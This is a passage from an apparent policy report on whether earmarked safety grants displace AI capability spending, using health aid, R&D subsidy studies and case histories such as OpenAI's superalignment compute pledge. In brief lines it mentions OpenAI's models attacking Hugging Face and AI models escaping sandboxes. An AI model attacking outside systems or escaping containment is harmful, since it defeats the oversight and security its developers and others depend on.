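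It may be hard to tell in time whether safety research will speed up capabilities. In 2017, researchers used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. More than five years passed before it became part of a product that changed how much companies invested in AI. A regulator classifying RLHF in its first year would probably have estimated that it had almost no spillover into capabilities.

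## Does earmarked safety money displace capability spending?

A grant for safety research can lower a developer's spending on capabilities, leave it unchanged or raise it, depending on how the developer then uses its own money and chips.

### What happens to the developer's own money

Suppose a foundation gives a developer g units that may go only to safety research, and the developer responds by withdrawing w units of its own money from safety research. Then

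rise in safety research = g − w

Suppose a developer receives g in earmarked safety money and withdraws w of its own money from safety research. The offset rate is w/g, and total safety spending rises by g − w. The developer can spend the withdrawn money however it likes. If it puts a fraction q of that money into capability research, capability spending rises by qw.

In this example, the developer has 100 units and already spends 5 of them on safety research. It either receives a grant of 5 units or is subject to a law that requires 10 units of safety research and protects customers.

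| Case | Capability research | Safety research, own money | Safety research, grant | Customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 5 | 0 | 45 | 100 |
| Grant, fully offset | 55 | 0 | 5 | 45 | 105 |
| Grant, fully additional | 50 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 105 |
| Legal minimum, fixed total | 45 | 10 | 0 | 45 | 100 |

With a full offset, the developer spends the grant on safety research, as promised, but moves its own five units to model training. Every receipt the foundation sees is for safety research, but its money has in effect paid for more capable models. Displacement, the fall in capability spending per unit given to safety, is −1.

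If the grant is fully additional, safety research doubles and the grant displaces no capability spending. But a developer that can't get more chips still has to take compute for the added research from something else.

The legal minimum brings no new money, so displacement is 1.

A developer can't withdraw more than it already spends on safety. If the same developer received 20 units, it could withdraw at most its own 5, so safety research would rise by at least 15. But few donors can give more than a large developer already spends on safety. Anthropic's safety compute probably costs a little under $400 million a quarter, so the company could fully offset almost any ordinary foundation grant.

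### When the total is growing

In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months, so a cut in capability research's share soon stops being a cut in its amount. If the share falls from 50 to 45 percent, capability research is back to its old amount when

45 × 2^(t/6) = 50

which gives t = 0.91 months, or about 28 days. If compute only tripled each year, it would take about 35 days.

Deeper cuts take longer to make up. The last column below uses Gan's assumptions about returns to compute, under which a developer at full speed reaches the endpoint in 18 months.

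| Capability share falls from 50% to | Old amount of compute regained after | Endpoint delayed by |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.9 months | 0.6 months |
| 35% | 3.1 months | 2.1 months |
| 25% | 6 months | 4.1 months |
| 5% | 19.9 months | 15.1 months |

The delay remains even after the developer's capability compute returns to its old amount. At a 45 percent share, the developer always has the capability compute it would have had 28 days earlier at 50 percent. It reaches the endpoint less than 28 days late only because it starts with the same models under either share and falls behind gradually.

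The cut in the top row displaces growth. After the first four weeks, capability researchers have more chips than they started with, but fewer than they would have had without the cut. Displacing existing work is more disruptive because the developer has to stop a training run or reassign people from other work.

A fast-growing developer can mostly avoid that disruption. If it gave every newly delivered chip to safety research, safety's share would rise from 5 to 10 percent in about two weeks, and no other team would lose chips it already had. Managers would probably accept this much more easily than cancelling a project. But diverting a new chip from a capability team affects the order in which researchers learn things as much as taking away an existing one, because either way the team can't use that chip to improve its models.

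Growth also makes an offset hard to see. Suppose a developer had planned to double all its spending over six months, including raising safety spending from 5 to 10 units. It then receives a safety grant of 5 units and leaves its own safety spending at 5. Its accounts show no cut, and total safety spending reaches 10 as planned, but it would have reached 10 without the grant. The developer now has 5 units to spend elsewhere.

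All of these calculations take the growth of compute as given. Gan defends this assumption for the period in the model because developers buy most of their chips well in advance. Over a longer period, a developer that serves fewer customers earns less and may buy fewer chips, so safety research that uses compute otherwise meant for customers could eventually slow capability research too.

### Health aid that governments offset

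There seems to be no good measurement of how AI developers respond to safety grants. The nearest evidence comes from governments that receive foreign aid for health care and can cut their own health budgets in response.

In 2010 a team led by Chunling Lu compared health aid with government spending across developing countries from 1995 to 2006. *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed* (Murray, Dieleman and colleagues, 2013) reports the team's estimate that for every dollar of health aid a government received, it spent 46 cents less of its own money on health (95 percent confidence interval 24 to 67 cents). At that rate, a five-unit grant to an AI developer would raise safety research by 2.7 units and free 2.3 units for other uses. If the developer divided the freed money between capability research and customers in their usual proportions, capability research would gain about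 1.2 units.

The estimate is disputed. Batniji and Bendavid (2013), in *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement*, cite a separate study by Farag and colleagues that found an offset of only 14 cents per dollar in low-income countries. They retracted their own earlier critique of Lu's work because of errors in their statistical model, but they still object that the average hides large differences. Some governments cut their own health spending as aid rose, while others maintained or increased it.

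Poor data may explain part of this. The World Health Organization's figures for government health spending include aid that passes through the government, so researchers subtract the aid to estimate what the government spent itself. If they overestimate the aid by a million dollars, they underestimate the government's own spending by the same amount, which makes it look as if aid replaced government spending. Even so, a more recent study of low- and middle-income countries, *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing*, also found that governments spend less of their own money on health when aid passes through their budgets.

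Like these governments, an AI developer has several uses for its money, and the donor cares about only one of them. But money that leaves a health budget may pay for schools or clean water, and Batniji and Bendavid cite a study in which aid that governments had diverted did about as much good as aid that stayed where donors intended. A developer would most likely spend the freed money on capability research, so the same offset rate does more damage in AI, where the donor wants safety research to catch up with capabilities.

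Offsets may also outlast the grant. In *How does domestic HIV/AIDS financing respond to declines in development assistance*, Haakenstad, Moses and colleagues summarize earlier research that found governments don't necessarily fill the gap when health aid falls. Murray and colleagues also consider it unknown whether governments put back as much when aid falls as they withdraw when it rises. In the AI example, a developer might move its own five units to model training when a grant arrives and leave them there when the grant ends, so that it does less safety research than before the grant.

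### Money that sticks where it lands

*The Flypaper Effect* (Inman 2008) reports that an extra dollar of grants raises local government spending by 30 cents to a full dollar, while an extra dollar of residents' income raises it by only 2 to 5 cents. Economists would have expected governments to offset far more than half of a grant, because a grant makes a community richer and people usually want to spend such gains on many things. The economist Arthur Okun named this the flypaper effect because money seems to stick where it hits.

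Grants may cause less of this spending than they appear to. Governments that already want to spend more on roads or schools try harder to win grants for them, so spending and grants rise together even if the grants change nothing. When the economist Brian Knight corrected for this in US highway grants, he could rule out that each grant dollar raised highway spending by a full dollar, but not that it raised spending by part of a dollar. The same problem applies to AI grants, because a developer that applies for a safety grant probably cares more about safety than one that doesn't, and might have expanded its safety team anyway.

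Inman describes four studies that avoid the problem by using money whose amount depended on something other than the recipient's plans.

| Source of the money | Extra spending per dollar | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal education aid that changed with new census figures | $1.00 in the first year | Gone after three years |
| Windfall tax revenue of US states after a 1986 reform | $0.40 | Yes |
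| States' legal settlement with the tobacco industry | $0.20, on tobacco control | Yes |
| Swedish aid to municipalities that had lost residents | $1.00 | Yes |

Most of this research measures whether a government keeps money or returns it to residents through lower taxes, not whether money for one purpose stays with that purpose. The tobacco settlement study comes closest, because it counted only spending on tobacco control. That spending hardly responded to residents' income, so even 20 cents per dollar is a noticeable effect.

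Inman thinks the best explanation is that voters can't fully control their officials, especially in large governments. In New York, school districts with more than 20,000 students used all of their state aid for extra spending, while smaller districts treated it much like any other income.

Something similar could happen inside a large AI company, where the head of a safety team defends its budget and senior managers have more urgent priorities than cutting it. The team would probably keep money for salaries more reliably than compute, because a company like Anthropic can move its chips between uses without laying anyone off. The effect might also wear off, as it did in the school districts. A three-year delay would still be long enough for a funder worried about an 18-month transition, although AI companies revise their plans much more often than school districts do.

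### Subsidies for company research

Studies of public research subsidies look more encouraging. Fornaro (2026), in *The impact of R&D policies*, reviews about twenty years of them and concludes that subsidies generally increase companies' total research instead of just replacing their own spending. An older survey that Fornaro summarizes found this in about 60 percent of studies, while the rest found either replacement or no clear effect. Another survey, *The Effects of R&D Subsidies and Publicly Performed R&D*, found that subsidies and private spending usually rise together, and that a minority of studies show partial replacement.

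However, the increase in companies' own spending is small. *The relative effectiveness of R&D tax credits and R&D subsidies* (Dimos, Pugh and colleagues, 2022) collected 347 estimates of the effect of subsidies from 25 studies. Only 8.4 percent of the estimates showed companies cutting their own research spending. But researchers and journals prefer clear positive results, which makes the published average too high. After correcting for this, the paper found that a dollar of public support leads a company to spend about 7.5 cents more of its own money, so its total research spending grows by about $1.08. An earlier analysis, *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies* (2016), also ruled out subsidies replacing companies' own spending, but found no evidence that they substantially increase it.

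These results are much weaker evidence about safety grants than they seem, because the studies measure only whether a company's own total research spending falls. In the fully offset case above, the developer spends 55 units of its own money on research before the grant (50 on capabilities and 5 on safety) and 55 afterwards (all on capabilities). A study of research subsidies would find that the grant replaced none of the developer's spending, even though it bought no extra safety research.

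Companies can also relabel what they already do. One study in Fornaro's review found that tax incentives in China increased research spending but also led firms to reclassify other expenses as research. An AI company could relabel existing work as safety research even more easily, since many projects make a model both safer and more useful.

The table applies the main estimates to a grant of five units. It includes a range that Batniji and Bendavid cite for grants between levels of government in the United States, where recipients diverted 10 to 75 cents of each dollar.

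| Type of money | What one dollar adds to the intended purpose | What five units would add |
|---|---|---|
| Health aid, Lu's estimate | 54 cents (33 to 76) | 2.7 units |
| Health aid, Farag's estimate | 86 cents | 4.3 units |
| Grants between US governments | 25 to 90 cents | 1.3 to 4.5 units |
| Research subsidies | $1.08, for research of any kind | 5.4 units, for research of any kind |

Health aid is the best of these comparisons, because the donor and the recipient often disagree about how to divide a budget. A reasonable guess is that a third to nine tenths of an ordinary safety grant to a developer adds to its safety spending, though the share could easily be lower for a developer that plans its budget carefully.

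### Grants that are harder to offset

A donor can make offsetting harder by offering a matching grant, which pays part of the cost and so rises with the recipient's own spending. Matching grants increase spending by more per dollar than fixed grants do, according to *The Stimulative Effects of Intergovernmental Grants* (Courant, Gramlich and Rubinfeld, 1979). A developer that withdrew its own money from safety research would also lose part of the grant.

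Some health donors use a similar rule. In *Development partner influence on domestic health financing contributions in Senegal*, one donor describes requiring the government to contribute at least 25 percent of what the donor provides. This may not prevent displacement. Officials in Senegal disagreed about whether the government still cut its own health spending in response to aid, and a government already spending more than the minimum could meet the rule without adding anything.

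Paying only for increases in research spending avoids subsidizing work that companies would have done anyway. Fornaro reports that research tax credits work best when they reward spending above a company's earlier level. A Dutch credit that applied to all research spending led small firms to do more research, but it cost the government more than it was worth because it also paid for so much research they would have done anyway.

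In AI, the baseline would have to grow with the company. Suppose a developer spends 5 units, or 5 percent of its compute, on safety, and a funder offers to pay half of any safety spending above 5 units. If the developer doubles in size over six months, it will spend 10 units on safety and collect 2.5 units without increasing safety's share of its compute. A baseline of 5 percent of all compute would prevent this.

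Displacement also depends on which project the money funds. Batniji and Bendavid suggest that governments are more likely to cut their own spending when aid covers things they already pay for than when it extends a program. They mention a study of Rwanda, Honduras and Thailand in which governments seem to have increased their own HIV spending as donors gave more. A foundation could similarly fund a study that a developer has already decided not to do, but it would need to know the developer's plans, and the developer has a reason to say it can't afford its favourite projects.

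Publicity can help when money never reaches its intended recipients. Inman recounts that schools in Uganda originally received only 15 cents of each dollar of central government aid meant for them, because district officials kept the rest. After reforms publicized the amounts and let village councils monitor the spending, schools received 85 cents. If an AI company published its own safety spending every quarter, donors could more easily notice an offset, though growth could still hide one.

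### Should customers or capability research pay?

Without new money, more compute for safety research has to be taken from customer services or capability research. Gan compares these two sources from the viewpoint of a regulator who wants to minimize the chance of catastrophe for a given loss of services to customers.

Cutting capability research also hurts customers, who must wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will no longer need after the endpoint. The size of this loss depends on how many of those chips could serve customers, since a chip bought for training may be poorly suited to answering their requests.

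Gan makes the comparison for a developer that already gives 14.8 percent of its compute to safety, 50 percent to capability research and 35.2 percent to customers. The table shows what happens when safety gets one more percentage point. It gives the loss in units of a customer services index, on which the 18 months at full speed are worth 31.3.

| Who gives up the point | Fall in total hazard | Cost to customers | Hazard removed per unit of cost |
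|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use all the freed chips | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if they can use none | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Taking the point from capability research removes 25 percent more hazard than taking it from customers, because the slowdown gives safety researchers more time. It's the better choice if customers could later use none of the freed chips. But if they could use all of them, the delay hurts customers so much that it's better to take the point from them now.

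The dividing line depends on the share of compute that customers get after the endpoint. In Gan's model, the value of services rises with the square root of that share, so finishing raises their value by

√(share after the endpoint / 0.352) − 1

Capability research is the cheaper source if services rise by less than about 34 percent, which happens when customers get less than 63.5 percent of compute after the endpoint. If customers got all the freed chips, their share would rise from 45 percent to 95 percent, and services would rise by 64 percent. If they got none, services would rise by only 13 percent.

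Gan's main case assumes that customers can use all the freed chips, so customers should pay, and the extra safety research displaces no capability research. Anthropic's accounts point the other way. With diminishing returns, a developer loses less speed by giving up one point out of 73 than one out of 50. Once capability research uses more than 64 percent of a developer's compute, cutting it is the better choice even if customers could use every freed chip. (This 64 percent describes capability research's share today. It is a different quantity from the 63.5 percent that customers would get after the endpoint.)

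Anthropic spent at least 62 percent of its compute budget on uses other than serving paying customers in 2025, just under the threshold, and at least 73 percent in the first half of 2026. Gan concludes that extra safety compute at such a company should come from capability research.

The margin is smaller than it looks, because not all of the 73 percent is capability research. Safety research probably accounts for around 4 points, and if free users and ordinary office work accounted for another 5, capability research would fall to the threshold. But since 73 percent is a minimum and much of Anthropic's internal use presumably helps to build new models, Gan's conclusion still seems more likely than not to apply to Anthropic.

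Other assumptions can change the answer too:

- **How much customers value extra service.** If the value of more service falls off much faster than in the main case, capability research should pay even when customers could use all the freed chips. If it falls off more slowly, customers should pay even when they could use none. Short-run data on how customers respond to prices suggest a fast decline, but their demand may be more flexible over several years.
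- **How productive safety research is.** At a tenth of the baseline productivity, the extra time is worth so little that customers should pay in both cases.
- **How much service customers can lose.** The main comparison uses the 11.5 percent limit. Above about 30 percent, they have so little compute left that capability research should give up the next point.

For a small safety budget, where the money comes from matters less than when it is spent. With the 11.5 percent limit and the money coming from customers, replacing a constant safety share with Gan's early schedule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 57.7 to 51.0 percent. Letting the regulator cut capability research as well lowers it by at most another 0.9 points. But if capability research starts at 65 percent of compute and customers can't use the freed chips, cutting it lowers the chance by 8.5 points. A rule that protects capability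 research could therefore be a serious mistake for a company with accounts like Anthropic's.

### Independent money and AI share prices

A donor can avoid much of the offset problem by giving to organizations that do only safety research, since they have no model training to shift their own money to. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave $36 million to one of them, Redwood Research, in November 2025. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to analyze the breach. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says that organizations like Redwood clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy. Berger has an interest in saying so, but it's hard to think of another donor who would have paid for such work ten years ago.

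Grants like this probably displace very little capability research. If Redwood rents chips or pays to use a company's models, it mostly competes with other customers when supply is short. It may hire someone who would otherwise have trained models, though a developer with billions of dollars can usually find a replacement. A more realistic worry is that developers will do less safety research themselves because outsiders do it for them. If OpenAI's own staff would otherwise have done all of the analysis, Redwood's work partly replaced theirs.

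The sums are also small next to the companies' budgets. Anthropic spends $36 million on compute and infrastructure in about eight hours. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient directed over $1 billion in 2025, but that covered all its causes, including global health and animal welfare.

Much more money may be coming. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders have promised to donate 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the initial price (AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026)). It also plans to put 5 percent of its shares, or about $75 billion, into a public benefit fund. Anthropic told Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, that its safety research will continue inside the company, so the fund isn't meant to replace the company's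 own safety budget.

Berger estimated that new AI fortunes could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. If 1 percent of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $400 million a year, roughly what Anthropic's safety compute costs in a quarter.

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that funding for independent scrutiny of advanced AI is coming to depend on the valuations of the AI companies being scrutinized. If Anthropic's shares lost half their value, the public benefit fund would shrink from $75 billion to $37.5 billion, and the founders' pledge would also halve.

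Whether this is a problem depends on why the shares fall. If AI turns out to be less capable than investors hoped, there is less danger to study and a smaller budget may be enough. But if a serious accident causes the fall, donors will have less to give just when safety researchers need more. Funding safety research from these shares also creates a conflict of interest, since a grantee that discovers a dangerous flaw could reduce the wealth that pays for its next grant. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple behind Coefficient, moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally, but the shares can still lose value.

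Donors can protect grantees by selling some shares while prices are high and promising several years of grants in cash. Many Anthropic employees can't do this yet, because they can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

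## What happened when money was set aside to study a technology's risks?

Studies of grants and subsidies can show how much earmarked money usually goes to its intended purpose, but they rarely follow a single promise from announcement to results. Four programs that reserved money or compute for studying a technology's dangers make this possible: US reactor research around 1970, the Human Genome Project, the US government's nanotechnology research and OpenAI's work on superintelligence. All four drew public criticism, which left good records but also means they probably include more failures than a random sample would.

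### Reactor safety and the breeder reactor

Around 1970, the US Atomic Energy Commission developed, promoted and licensed nuclear reactors. One official, Milton Shaw, ran both reactor development and reactor safety research. Much of the development money went to the breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses. President Nixon called it the country's best hope for cheap, clean energy. The physicist Thomas Cochran put federal spending on the main breeder design at $682 million from 1969 through 1972. The design's share of federal energy research spending rose from 37 to 45 percent in those four years.

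Congress also gave the AEC money for reactor safety research. Robert Gillette, a reporter for the journal Science, found that from 1965 through 1968 the AEC diverted or didn't spend $12 million of this money. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a chapter written soon after these events, adds that Shaw's office spent some of the money meant for conventional reactor safety on developing the breeder.

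The $12 million was 8.5 percent of what Congress had provided, which implies a safety budget of about $35 million a year. The breeder could have gained at most $12 million this way in those years, because some of that money went unspent. At $3 million a year, it would have made little difference to a breeder program that soon cost $170 million a year, but it mattered much more to the safety researchers.

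Safety research on conventional reactors probably lost more money to a shift in spending that broke no rules. Of the money the AEC did spend on safety, a growing share went to systems for future breeder reactors. This still counted as reactor safety research, but it did nothing for the dozens of conventional reactors that utilities were already building.

One neglected subject was emergency cooling. A large reactor held about a hundred tons of uranium in tens of thousands of thin rods, and water flowing between the rods carried away the heat. If a pipe broke and the water escaped, the chain reaction would stop, but radioactivity would keep heating the rods. An emergency system had to flood the core again within about a minute, or the fuel would start to melt and could eventually burn through the steel vessel and the concrete floor.

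Engineers had designed these emergency cooling systems almost entirely from simplified computer calculations, although the AEC's own advisory committee had spent years asking for realistic tests. In late 1970, a laboratory in Idaho ran small tests in which steam swept the emergency water out through the same break that had let the original water escape. The computer programs had predicted the wrong result, and the AEC relied on such programs to approve real reactors. The test model was too crude to prove that a real reactor would fail, but by then utilities were investing tens of billions of dollars in reactors.

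The bad news helped the AEC ask for more safety money. One of its managers told a congressional committee in May 1971 that if things had looked better, they might not have been allowed to come and ask. In June, however, the AEC cancelled experiments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in which fuel rods had swollen and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the limit in its interim cooling rules. The AEC adopted those rules the same month, and every reactor that was running or waiting for a licence could meet them.

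Critics then raised emergency cooling in one local licensing case after another, and the AEC agreed to hold national hearings, which began in January 1972. The most active critics belonged to the Union of Concerned Scientists, a small group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its chief technical expert later admitted that in mid-1971 he had been unsure how the two main types of reactor differed. But the group had visited Oak Ridge and found that the AEC's own experts there mostly agreed with it.

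The hearings made that disagreement public. Under threat of a lawsuit, the AEC released internal memos. In one, written weeks before the rules came out, two of its specialists warned that nobody could predict the cooling system's performance well enough to base licences on it. An Oak Ridge scientist read out the names of 28 colleagues who shared his doubts. The head of the group that wrote the rules conceded that one member, who thought the rules too lax, understood the disputed point better than he did.

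At the hearings, the Idaho contractor's nuclear safety manager testified that his laboratory had been forced to remove almost all discussion of what the failed tests meant for real reactors. Shaw accepted that this was "censoring" in a sense, and said reports should contain facts, not speculation. The safety manager later lost his position, as did one of the two people who wrote the memo. Officials denied that the manager's testimony was the reason.

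The chapter takes the critics' side, and Shaw insisted throughout that the rules were adequate. Still, the strongest evidence against him came from researchers he funded. The AEC announced new cooling requirements in December 1973. A year later, Congress voted to abolish the AEC and give reactor development and licensing to separate agencies.

Safety research produced understanding even on a reduced budget, but it lacked a manager who wanted the results. If the AEC had spent the missing $12 million on more tests in Idaho, Shaw's office could have edited those reports too.

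### The Human Genome Project's fixed percentage

In 1988 James Watson, who headed the US government's new genome research office, responded to a reporter's question at a press conference by announcing on the spot that he would spend 3 to 5 percent of the office's budget on the ethical, legal and social implications of genetics, or ELSI. Researchers would study questions such as who may see a person's genetic test results and how doctors should use tests for diseases they can't cure.

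Watson seems to have consulted nobody about the idea, but Congress wrote it into law, and the share at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) rose from 3 to 5 percent. The Department of Energy, the other US agency in the project, spent 3 percent of its own genome budget, mainly on education and policy studies.

The Institute of Medicine's *Society's Choices* (1995) describes the Human Genome Project as a 15-year effort costing about $3 billion. A 3 to 5 percent share for research on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) would have been $90 million to $150 million in total, or $6 million to $10 million a year, which is a large sum for scholars whose main expense is salaries.

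This probably didn't slow the science much. Even if progress had been proportional to money, a cut of 3 to 5 percent would have delayed a 15-year project by only six to nine months, and by less if there were diminishing returns. The project finished in 2003, about two years early. Geneticists might not have received the money otherwise, since some members of Congress may have found a genome project with an ethics program easier to support.

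The set-aside created a field of research that hardly existed before, with lawyers, philosophers, doctors and social scientists working on the same questions. The NIH's genome institute still funds it. It is less clear whether anyone acted on the results. Hoke reported in *Genome Project Ethics Office Is Achieving New Prominence In National Policy Debates* that the program's influence on decision-makers was growing as its first results were about to appear, but the Institute of Medicine's chapter on the program is titled "A Missed Opportunity?"

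One problem was the program's place in government. Its working group had to guide the research and advise on policy, but it was only a joint subcommittee of two advisory councils. The Joint NIH/DOE Committee that evaluated the program found these duties far too broad for any single body and the group too low in rank for some of the policy work. It recommended dividing the duties among several committees at more suitable levels. The ethicist Thomas Murray, a member of the working group, had warned in 1992 that it had no power to regulate anyone or to speak for the public. He worried that people who believed it did might become less vigilant.

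Critics fairly point out that ELSI research barely changed the genome project itself, but most of the researchers were studying what insurers, employers and doctors would do with genetic information. All of their findings could have been right without giving anyone a reason to sequence DNA differently. By contrast, if researchers find out how an AI model escapes its sandbox, the developer can use that finding when training the next model. An AI safety team therefore has a better chance of changing the technology, as long as its managers have to respond to what it finds.

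### Counting nanotechnology safety research

Nanotechnology means controlling matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. Materials this small can behave in unusual ways, which makes them useful but their effects on health hard to predict. The US government started the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2001 to speed up the technology. Senators had also expected the initiative to ensure enough research on the risks to health and the environment, according to their letter described in Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Requests GAO Review of NNI*.

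The initiative had no money of its own and couldn't tell agencies what to study. It added up the spending they reported. For 2006, it reported that $37.7 million out of $1.3 billion, or about 3 percent, had gone to research mainly about risks.

Congress asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its auditing agency, to check. GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2008) reviewed 119 projects at the five agencies that accounted for 96 percent of this money, and concluded that 22 of the projects, worth $6.5 million, were not mainly about risks. Many of the 22 used nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazards. Developing a better water filter may help the environment, but it doesn't show whether nanomaterials are dangerous.

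The agencies don't seem to have been trying to deceive anyone. Until 2004 the government had a separate category for nanotechnology that improved the environment. When it dropped that category, the agencies put the leftover projects under the closest heading, risk research.

The official count also missed some safety work. It included none of the 15 risk studies that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had paid for out of its operating budget. NIH projects on drug delivery also produced findings useful for safety, because they showed how nanomaterials behave in the body, but they were counted as medical research.

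A 2008 strategy from the National Nanotechnology Initiative listed 246 projects and cited $68 million of risk research in 2006. Andrew Maynard, a scientist at a Washington research center who had helped coordinate the government's risk research, used a stricter test. He told Congress that only 62 of the projects were highly relevant to risks (Maynard, 2008, *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008*). He and his colleagues had judged each project from its published summary, and they also found relevant projects that the strategy had missed.

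| What the count includes | Spending in 2006 | Share of all nanotechnology research |
|---|---|---|
| The 2008 strategy's figure | $68 million | 5.2% |
| The official annual figure | $37.7 million | 2.9% |
| Projects at five agencies that GAO accepted as mainly about risks | $30.5 million | 2.3% |
| Highly or substantially relevant projects on the strategy's list, by Maynard's count | $28.9 million | 2.2% |
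| All highly relevant projects Maynard could find | $20.4 million | 1.6% |
| Highly relevant projects on the strategy's list, by Maynard's count | $12.8 million | 1.0% |

The highest figure is more than five times the lowest, and both are for the same government in the same year. Maynard wanted Congress to spend more, so he had a reason to prefer a strict test. But he agreed that all 246 projects had some relevance and belonged on the list. He objected that the strategy gave neither a relevance rating nor a cost for each project, so nobody could see what the $68 million had bought. He called any such total "worthless" without public data on individual projects.

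By 2010, reported spending on risk research had reached $90 million, about 5 percent of the total. GAO checked again in *Nanotechnology* (2012), this time at seven agencies that reported $91.4 million. It couldn't confirm that 43 of their 236 projects, worth $15.5 million, were mainly about risks. That was about a sixth of the money, roughly the same share as in its earlier check. GAO had recommended better instructions for the agencies in 2008, and the White House science office had broadly agreed, but the office still hadn't issued them four years later.

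Most of the growth was probably real, since the doubtful share hardly changed. The two counts cover different agencies, and the second includes some money from the 2009 economic stimulus. Among the five agencies that GAO checked both times, funding for research that was clearly about risks grew by roughly 80 percent after inflation, excluding the stimulus money.

The money for risk research didn't have to come from existing work. Annual nanotechnology funding grew by about $600 million between 2006 and 2010, and only about $50 million of the increase went to risk research. Maynard had asked for at least 10 percent of total funding, which would have been $190 million in 2010.

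Researchers learned some useful things. Government scientists reported that carbon nanotubes harmed the lungs of rats, and that tiny particles of titanium dioxide might cause cancer in workers who inhaled them. The same material in sunscreen seemed unlikely to get far through the skin. Another report found that silver particles, which manufacturers add to socks to kill bacteria, can wash out and may harm the bacteria that clean wastewater.

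It is harder to say whether these were the most urgent things to learn. In 2007 the government ranked five research needs concerning nanomaterials in the environment. Of the 25 projects on that subject in 2006, three had addressed the top need and 11 the fourth. The agencies had chosen those projects before the ranking existed, but the result shows that when each agency picks its own projects, few of them may address the most urgent need.

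### OpenAI's 20 percent

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team led by Jan Leike and co-founder Ilya Sutskever. Its goal was to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. The plan was to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one, then use vast amounts of compute to run it on the rest of the problem. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

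OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by July 2023, which was a fixed amount, but didn't say how much the team could use each year. One person familiar with the team told Fortune that OpenAI never explained this. It could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. Readers who missed the words "to date" in the promise could also think the team would get a fifth of all OpenAI's compute as the total grew. The South China Morning Post left those words out, though it still referred to compute that OpenAI "has secured".

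The table compares these readings on the assumption that the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and that the company's total tripled each year, as its spending on compute roughly has. OpenAI would then have 4,000 units over the four years.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of all compute over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 2% |
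| 5% of the 2023 amount every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 1% a year at first, the rest in year 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 0.5% |
| 20% of all compute as it grows | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 20% |

The team would get 40 times as much compute under the most generous interpretation as under the least generous. Many people who heard "20 percent" in 2023 probably imagined something like the amount in the last row.

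Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever left, and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team, which had about 25 members left. According to Goldman and Kahn (2024), Bloomberg reported that the company would merge the team into its wider research.

A few days later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team had never received close to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter and gave the team far less than it had promised. The team could ask for extra chips between budgets, but senior managers routinely refused.

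All six sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares. They disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said that it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Altman returned within days. The other said that the team had been short of compute from the beginning. But all six agreed that the team was short of compute, and Leike had said so under his own name. Under the quarterly budgets they described, managers could find a more urgent use for the chips every three months, so a four-year promise could fail without anyone deciding to break it.

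OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already replied to Leike in a public post, thanking him and agreeing that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They said OpenAI would put much more weight on testing the models it was developing than on theories about future ones. The company also said it had moved the team's researchers into its wider research arm so they wouldn't be isolated.

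In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes suggests that the new structure may have had advantages, but thinks critics had good reason to doubt that it would give safety enough priority. Safety researchers who work beside the people training a model can probably get access to it sooner. But when the two groups share a budget, it is much harder to tell how much compute goes to safety.

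OpenAI has a possible defence. It promised the compute to a problem and said it expected many teams to contribute, so work elsewhere in the company might count. The four years also don't end until July 2027. If the promise is interpreted as the smallest amount of compute it could mean, OpenAI could meet all of it in the final year with less than 1 percent of that year's compute, and may already have met it. But OpenAI hasn't published a total, and a promise this easy to meet wouldn't have impressed many people in 2023.

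The most specific figure published since then is second-hand. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an online summary of a 2026 investigation by The New Yorker, puts the team's actual share at 1 to 2 percent, often on the oldest hardware. If this means 1 to 2 percent of the compute secured by July 2023, it would fit the slow start in the third row of the table. The team ended before anyone could see whether its share would grow. A share of chips also overstates the share of computing power when the chips are old, because an old chip does less work per hour. The 20 percent monitoring overhead that Constantin reported is unrelated to the pledge.

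The team did produce some research, including experiments published in December 2023 on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Claude agents worked on the same problem in 2026. One of Kahn's sources said that a lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. This is plausible, since the original plan depended on running automated researchers at a huge scale.

### Who controlled the money, and who counted it

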